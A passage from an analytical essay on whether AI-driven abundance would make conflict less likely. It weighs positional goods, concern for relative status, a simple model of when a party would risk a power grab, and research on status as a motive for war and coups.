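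Imas had pointed out that today's rich spend heavily on human services, and suggested that everyone might do so once they were rich. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell objected that this comparison holds the range of available goods fixed. The spending of someone with forty times the average income in medieval England would be a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money now. This is a strong objection to predicting future spending from that of today's rich. Imas granted in the interview that if new machine-made goods appeared fast enough, the share of income going to labour could fall to zero, and said that economists lack the data on demand to settle the question.

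New goods would have mixed effects on the case for peace. They could draw spending away from beach houses and hold down the price, as in the version of the example where people spend only 1% on them. But they would also give rich people new reasons to want more money. Someone who has every comfort available today might still pay a great deal for a treatment that adds decades of healthy life. Continual invention could therefore delay the satiation that would help Drexler's argument most.

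### Aims without a limit

Some people may never run out of uses for wealth. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares instead of spending it, and that Elon Musk talks about building launch systems on the Moon. Trammell argued that people whose wants are never satisfied will tend to save more and could eventually own most of the wealth. If two equal fortunes compound at 10% and 5% a year, the first will make up about 91% of their combined value after 50 years and 99% after a century.

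Great fortunes have not taken over the economy in this way so far. Trammell attributes this to heirs squandering them or foundations spending them, and says much longer lives could remove that check. Imas replied that people usually accumulate wealth to win admiration, and that the great industrialists built libraries. But he had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions would be enough for great fortunes to take over the economy.

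Some aims are scope-sensitive, meaning that more resources always serve them, whatever others own. Trammell gave the example of a utilitarian who wants to use the energy of distant stars to create happy beings. Such aims are easy to confuse with positional ones because in both cases the person always wants more. But if everyone's resources doubled, the utilitarian could create twice as many happy beings, while someone who wants to be the richest person alive would be no closer to that goal.

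Growth can therefore satisfy scope-sensitive aims in a way it can't satisfy positional ones, and people with scope-sensitive aims could agree to divide the stars. These aims are still a problem for Drexler, because someone who values the thousandth galaxy as much as the first has linear utility and would accept a large risk to take nearly everything.

Trammell distinguished the utilitarian's project from a second reason to accumulate wealth, the desire for political, philosophical or religious influence. He described this as an arms race over what society looks like and what people believe. The underlying aim may be scope-sensitive, since a missionary wants as many converts as possible, but the contest is positional because no one can hold two opposed faiths. Suppose two movements spend equal amounts on persuasion and each wins half the public. If both budgets grow a thousandfold, each movement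 may still have half, but if only one grows, that movement accounts for 99.9% of the spending.

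## Whether rivalry over position leads to war and seizures of power

Most contests over position involve no violence. Bidders for a beach house drive up the rent and Frank's workers take dangerous jobs, but they don't attack one another. Positional goods threaten the peace Drexler hopes for only if people would still want them enough to risk using force amid abundance.

### Relative standing in the two-party model

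Suppose each party in Drexler's two-party case also cares about its standing relative to its rival. Let *x* be a party's resources and *y* its rival's, each as a multiple of what that party holds today. The party's utility is (1 − *w*) ln *x* + *w* ln(*x*/*y*), where *w* runs from 0, for a party indifferent to its rival's wealth, to 1, for a party that cares only about relative standing. As before, each party can accept an even split of the enlarged total or try to take 90% of it, and a failed attempt leaves both with what they hold today.

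If total resources grow by a factor *G*, an even split is worth (1 − *w*) ln *G*, because the parties stay level and the second term is zero. A successful grab is worth (1 − *w*) ln(1.8*G*) + *w* ln 9, because the winner ends up nine times as rich as the loser. A failed grab is worth zero. The table gives the highest risk of failure at which attempting a grab still has a higher expected value than an even split.

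| Weight on relative standing (*w*) | 1.5-fold growth | 1,000-fold growth | Millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 29% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 75% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Growth still discourages a grab whenever *w* is below 1, but its effect is weaker. At *w* = 0.5, resources would have to grow more than a hundred trillion-fold to bring the threshold down to 8%. At *w* = 1, growth has no effect on the threshold.

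The Harvard survey by Solnick and Hemenway gives a rough idea of a realistic value for *w*. About half the respondents chose a lower income that put them ahead of others. Someone with this utility function would be indifferent between the two incomes if *w* were one third, so the median was near that value. With 1,000-fold growth, this gives a threshold of about 20%. But the question was about salaries, and people who reach the top of a government or an army may care more about rank than university staff do.

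Satiation helped Drexler's argument when standing did not matter, but it weakens the argument when people also care about standing. If material well-being approaches a ceiling, as in the earlier 1 − 1/*x* example, while the desire for standing does not, the threshold at *w* = 0.5 and 1,000-fold growth is about 69%, and further growth barely changes it. The exact figure depends on how one scales the two terms against each other, but the change occurs for the reason Hirsch gave, which is that people who have all the material goods they want can still gain only in rank.

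The model's most serious omission is that a failed grab may leave the aggressor subjugated. The threshold in the bottom row of the table is 100% only because failure in the model restores equality, so a party that cares only about rank has nothing to lose. If failure instead destroys the expansion and leaves the aggressor with a tenth of the original stock, the threshold with 1,000-fold growth falls to 21% at *w* = 0.5 and 42% at *w* = 0.9. At *w* = 1 it is 50% regardless of growth. Caring about rank therefore also makes defeat worse, although a party that cares only about rank would still attempt any grab that is more likely to succeed than fail.

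Fear of subjugation can also make war more likely, since a party that expects its rival to try to seize power has a reason to strike first. The model also starts with the parties as equals, but a leading power would lose rank by accepting an even split, so it could see the bargain that Drexler considers fair as a defeat.

### Schweller's argument about states

In a chapter of *Unipolar Politics* (1999), edited by Kapstein and Mastanduno, the political scientist Randall Schweller applied Hirsch's theory to states. He argued that growth can make conflict worse, because prestige and leadership stay fixed in supply even if every country doubles its output. Many liberals, by contrast, expected prosperity to make the great powers more peaceful.

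Schweller described three ways this could happen. The first is pressure to keep up with rivals. A richer state can afford a larger navy or a more impressive space programme, and its rivals have to spend more just to hold their place, like Hirsch's crowd on tiptoe. The second is relative deprivation, the resentment people feel when they do worse than those they compare themselves with, even if they are doing better than before. People in a country growing by 3% a year may feel that it is failing if its neighbour is growing by 8%. The third is status inconsistency, when a state ranks higher on one measure than on another. A country may become one of the world's largest economies while older powers still exclude it from their councils, and it may use force to win the recognition its leaders think it has earned.

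Relative deprivation and status inconsistency depend on uneven growth. If every country's output rose a thousandfold together, no country would fall behind or outgrow the status that others grant it. In Drexler's thought experiment, everyone becomes richer and relative wealth stays the same, which rules out both problems by assumption. An expansion that began in the one or two countries with the best AI would be uneven, so it would not avoid them.

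Schweller cited a 1990 poll in which most Americans said they would rather the United States and Japan both grow more slowly than both grow faster with Japan ahead. The answers fit his theory, but the respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and some may have worried about what a richer Japan could do to American industry. The two countries also remained allies throughout their economic rivalry.

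Schweller acknowledged that rivalry among the great powers had moved from battlefields to markets. The publisher's description of Kapstein and Mastanduno's volume likewise describes great-power wars as unlikely and positional conflicts over resources and markets as likely to continue. Schweller defined positional conflict more narrowly, as a struggle over who dominates whom, in which at least one side seeks to subjugate or destroy the other. A dispute over car exports does not meet that definition. His mechanisms explain why states would go on competing as they grew richer, but not when a state would stop competing through trade and start a war.

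### Status as a motive for war

The strongest historical claim that states fight over status comes from the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow. In *Why Nations Fight*, Lebow (2012) summarises his coding of who started each of 94 wars since 1648, and why. All the wars involved great powers or states aspiring to be great powers. Standing was a primary or secondary motive in 62 of them, security in 19, revenge in 11 and material interest in 8, with some wars counted under more than one heading. In his essay *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow adds that the most aggressive states have been rising powers seeking recognition and dominant powers seeking hegemony.

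If this is right, abundance would remove a motive that has rarely caused wars between great powers and leave the most common one in place. But the coding requires judging what rulers wanted, sometimes more than three centuries ago, and rulers may have misstated their motives, for example by citing honour when they wanted a province or security when they wanted glory. The data set also includes only wars. Rulers wanted standing in peacetime too, so a count of wars can't show how much that desire raised the risk of war.

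Lebow's history also gives Drexler some support. Wars for material gain mostly took place in the eighteenth century or earlier, when rulers thought the world's wealth was fixed. Once they learned from Adam Smith and later economists that it could grow, they had less reason to fight over it. Drexler hopes AI will bring about a similar change of mind. But by Lebow's account, the new view of wealth emerged in the late eighteenth century, became conventional wisdom only in the late nineteenth, and did not restrain war for at least another fifty years. A transition to AGI might allow far less time for such a change.

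Jonathan Renshon's *Status Deficits and War* (2016) avoids the problem of looking only at wars by comparing states that had less standing than they might expect with states that did not. It measures each state's standing from its position in a network of international ties. States with a status deficit were significantly more likely to start wars and militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The link was especially strong when Renshon compared states with others in their own community instead of with the whole world. This resembles Frank's view that people compare themselves mainly with those nearby.

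A later study by Seulah Choi in the *Journal of Peace Research*, covering nearly 200 years of disputes, also found that states were more likely to start conflicts when their ties to several diplomatic communities were weakening. A state can therefore become dangerous by losing standing as well as by failing to gain it. In both studies, though, something else could cause both the loss of standing and the aggression. For example, a country that has just had a revolution may lose its embassies and also attack its neighbours.

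Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) reports that decades of research had produced divergent findings and little evidence that status concerns cause conflict. He therefore tried to isolate the effect of status in experiments with political and military leaders. An H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his later book calls his experimental evidence persuasive and notes that the effect of status threats on escalation depended on people's dispositions as well as their situation. Who reaches power may therefore matter as much as how abundant resources are.

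Equality between states may not prevent conflict either. *Power Positions* (Hafner-Burton and Montgomery, 2006) used data on membership of international organisations from 1885 to 1992 and found more conflict where many states occupied equivalent positions and less where differences in prestige were large. A clear hierarchy may leave states less to fight about. This is a problem for a plan to keep the peace by dividing the gains evenly, although a peace that rests on one state's dominance falls well short of what Drexler means by a Paretotopian outcome.

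### Whether fighting wins status

A state that wants status has a reason to fight only if it thinks fighting will raise its status. Renshon found that starting a conflict and winning one both improved a state's status over the following five and ten years. Ward (2020), in *Status from fighting*, traced much of this kind of result to a statistical error. Powerful states may start more disputes and also rise in diplomatic rank for other reasons, so researchers have to adjust for material power. Ward showed that the usual adjustment assumes a straight-line relationship between power and changes in rank, when the real relationship is curved. When Ward allowed for the curve, the estimated benefit of starting a dispute disappeared and the benefit of winning one shrank.

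Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 suggests that whether rivalry over position leads to war depends on whose opinion a state cares about. Røren's *The Belligerent Bear* examines American opinion pieces about the great powers from 2010 to 2019. Before the annexation, writers described Russia as a fallen superpower that could not regain its old rank. By 2019 many of them grouped it with the United States and China as a rival great power, though they condemned the annexation. The G-8, a club of leading industrial countries, expelled Russia over the annexation, but Russia kept its position on the UN Security Council. Newspaper columns are an indirect measure of how governments rank each other, but a leader who wanted recognition as a great power could reasonably have concluded that the annexation had worked.

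In *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four recent books, Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent are more sceptical of the whole field. They found that researchers use "status" to mean both standing in a hierarchy and membership of a group. The difference matters for abundance because only one state can be first in a hierarchy, while the great powers can admit a newcomer to their group without any of them leaving, although each new member makes the group less exclusive. MacDonald and Parent also argue that researchers may have overlooked cases in which status helps states avoid conflict and cooperate. Giving a rising power a seat in an important international forum may satisfy it with a smaller concession than giving it territory.

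### Ambition within states

Countries can also have more people who want positions of power than they have positions. Peter Turchin, who studies historical patterns of political instability, calls this "elite overproduction". In *End Times* (2023), he argues that some of those who miss out turn against the system and recruit supporters from the rest of the population. By Turchin's count, the number of American households worth at least $10 million, adjusted for inflation, grew about tenfold between 1983 and 2019, while the country still had one president and 100 senators.

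On this account, an economy that made everyone rich could produce very many frustrated candidates for elite positions. Turchin also blames falling living standards among ordinary people, whose discontent ambitious outsiders exploit, but he considers competition and conflict within the elite more important. Widely shared abundance would remove much of the discontent but not the competition. His theory therefore gives more reason to worry about growth that enriches a large minority than about growth that enriches everyone, though it applies to both. In 2010 Turchin predicted that American instability would peak around 2020, and the unrest that year made the forecast look accurate. But one forecast cannot separate the effect of elite rivalry from that of other possible causes, such as the pandemic that year.

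Research on zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group can gain only at another's expense, is more encouraging. Using international data and a survey of about 20,000 Americans, Chinoy, Nunn, Sequeira and colleagues found that people who had grown up during faster economic growth were less likely to think this way. If growth of 3% or 4% a year can make people less suspicious of each other's gains, much faster growth might reduce that suspicion further.

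The international data come from a question about whether people can get rich only at others' expense or whether wealth can grow enough for everyone. Someone who believes wealth can grow enough for everyone can still know that only one candidate wins an election. Growth may therefore weaken the mistaken belief that one person's wealth must come at another's expense, without changing what people correctly believe about power. Growth could still make politics calmer, because many people who support a hard-line leader don't want office themselves but fear that another group is taking their jobs or homes.

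### Power over others

Prices can settle many positional contests. If two people want the same beach house, the richer one can outbid the other, who is disappointed but no worse off than before the sale. Rules can settle others, including sports championships and competitions for most jobs. The loser usually accepts the result because the winner gains only the prize and the loser can try again.

Power over others is harder to share. In the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, O'Neill distinguished power over someone from power to do something. Abundance greatly increases power to do things, since a person with more machines can travel further and build more, but it does not increase the total amount of power over others in the same way. If one person commands another, the other must obey, and they cannot both have the final say over the same decision, even if both become a thousand times richer.

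A general who takes over a government in a coup gains command of the army, the police and the courts, and can use them to prevent the losers from competing again. The rivals can't settle the matter beforehand with a payment, because the new ruler could later take back whatever the losers had received. This is the commitment problem that Fearon identified between states, and it is worse inside a country if nobody is left with the means to resist.

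Elections show that people can compete for power without war or coups. The winner holds office for a few years under laws that protect the loser, who keeps property, a vote and the chance to run again. In the model, at *w* = 0.5 and 1,000-fold growth, a party will attempt to take 90% of the total if the risk of failure is below 29%. If institutions hold the winner to 60%, the threshold falls to 8%. In this example, limiting the prize lowers the threshold as much as increasing growth from a thousandfold to more than a hundred trillion-fold. But a coup is an attempt to remove these limits, so they help only if the person attempting it cannot remove them.

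### What restrains rivals

War is expensive, and states that start wars usually fail to get what they want. Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, reports that since 1648 initiators have won only about half their wars militarily and have achieved their political aims in about a quarter. Conquest has also become harder because an invader that defeats an army must now also control a population that nationalism may mobilise and outsiders may arm. By Lebow's count, no two great powers have fought a war with each other since 1945. John Mueller notes in his endorsement of the book that nearly all of Lebow's 88 cases of interstate force since then took place in what used to be called the Third World.

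These losses deter only leaders who consider them. Lebow found serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the uses of force since 1945. In many cases leaders ignored information that should have worried them. This is a problem for Drexler as well as for his critics, because a threshold of 8% or 29% has no effect on someone who has not estimated the risk. A seizure of power at home may also avoid the losses of conquest, since the plotters already control part of the state and do not have to occupy a foreign country.

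States can also seek standing peacefully. This is easier because there are many status ladders, so a country can seek admiration for its science or its aid budget. Canada and Japan routinely came top when BBC World Service polls asked which countries had a positive influence, and neither owed this to its army. Lebow argues that starting a war without international approval now tends to lower a state's standing, as the invasion of Iraq did for the United States. But he thinks the great powers have been among the slowest to accept that war no longer brings prestige. The United States has initiated more of the cases in his data set than any other country, followed by Russia. The great powers are also the states most likely to lead in AI.

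If everyone were secure and well off, people would have less to lose from political defeat. A defeated politician in a poor country may lose a livelihood along with the office, and supporters may lose the jobs and protection that came with it. With universal comfort, they would lose little more than pride. Consistent with this, John Londregan and Keith Poole found in 1990 that coups were far rarer in rich countries than in poor ones. Comfort matters most for followers. A president may care about being the most powerful person in the world, but a conscript gains very little from that and would risk a comfortable life by fighting for it.

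This reply assumes that the losers keep their comfort, which a ruler with unchecked power could take away. It also assumes that a leader needs followers. Governments have so far depended on soldiers to fight, officials to collect taxes and workers to produce something worth taxing, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems and robots did all of this work, a leader who wanted to dominate others could do so without persuading many people to help.
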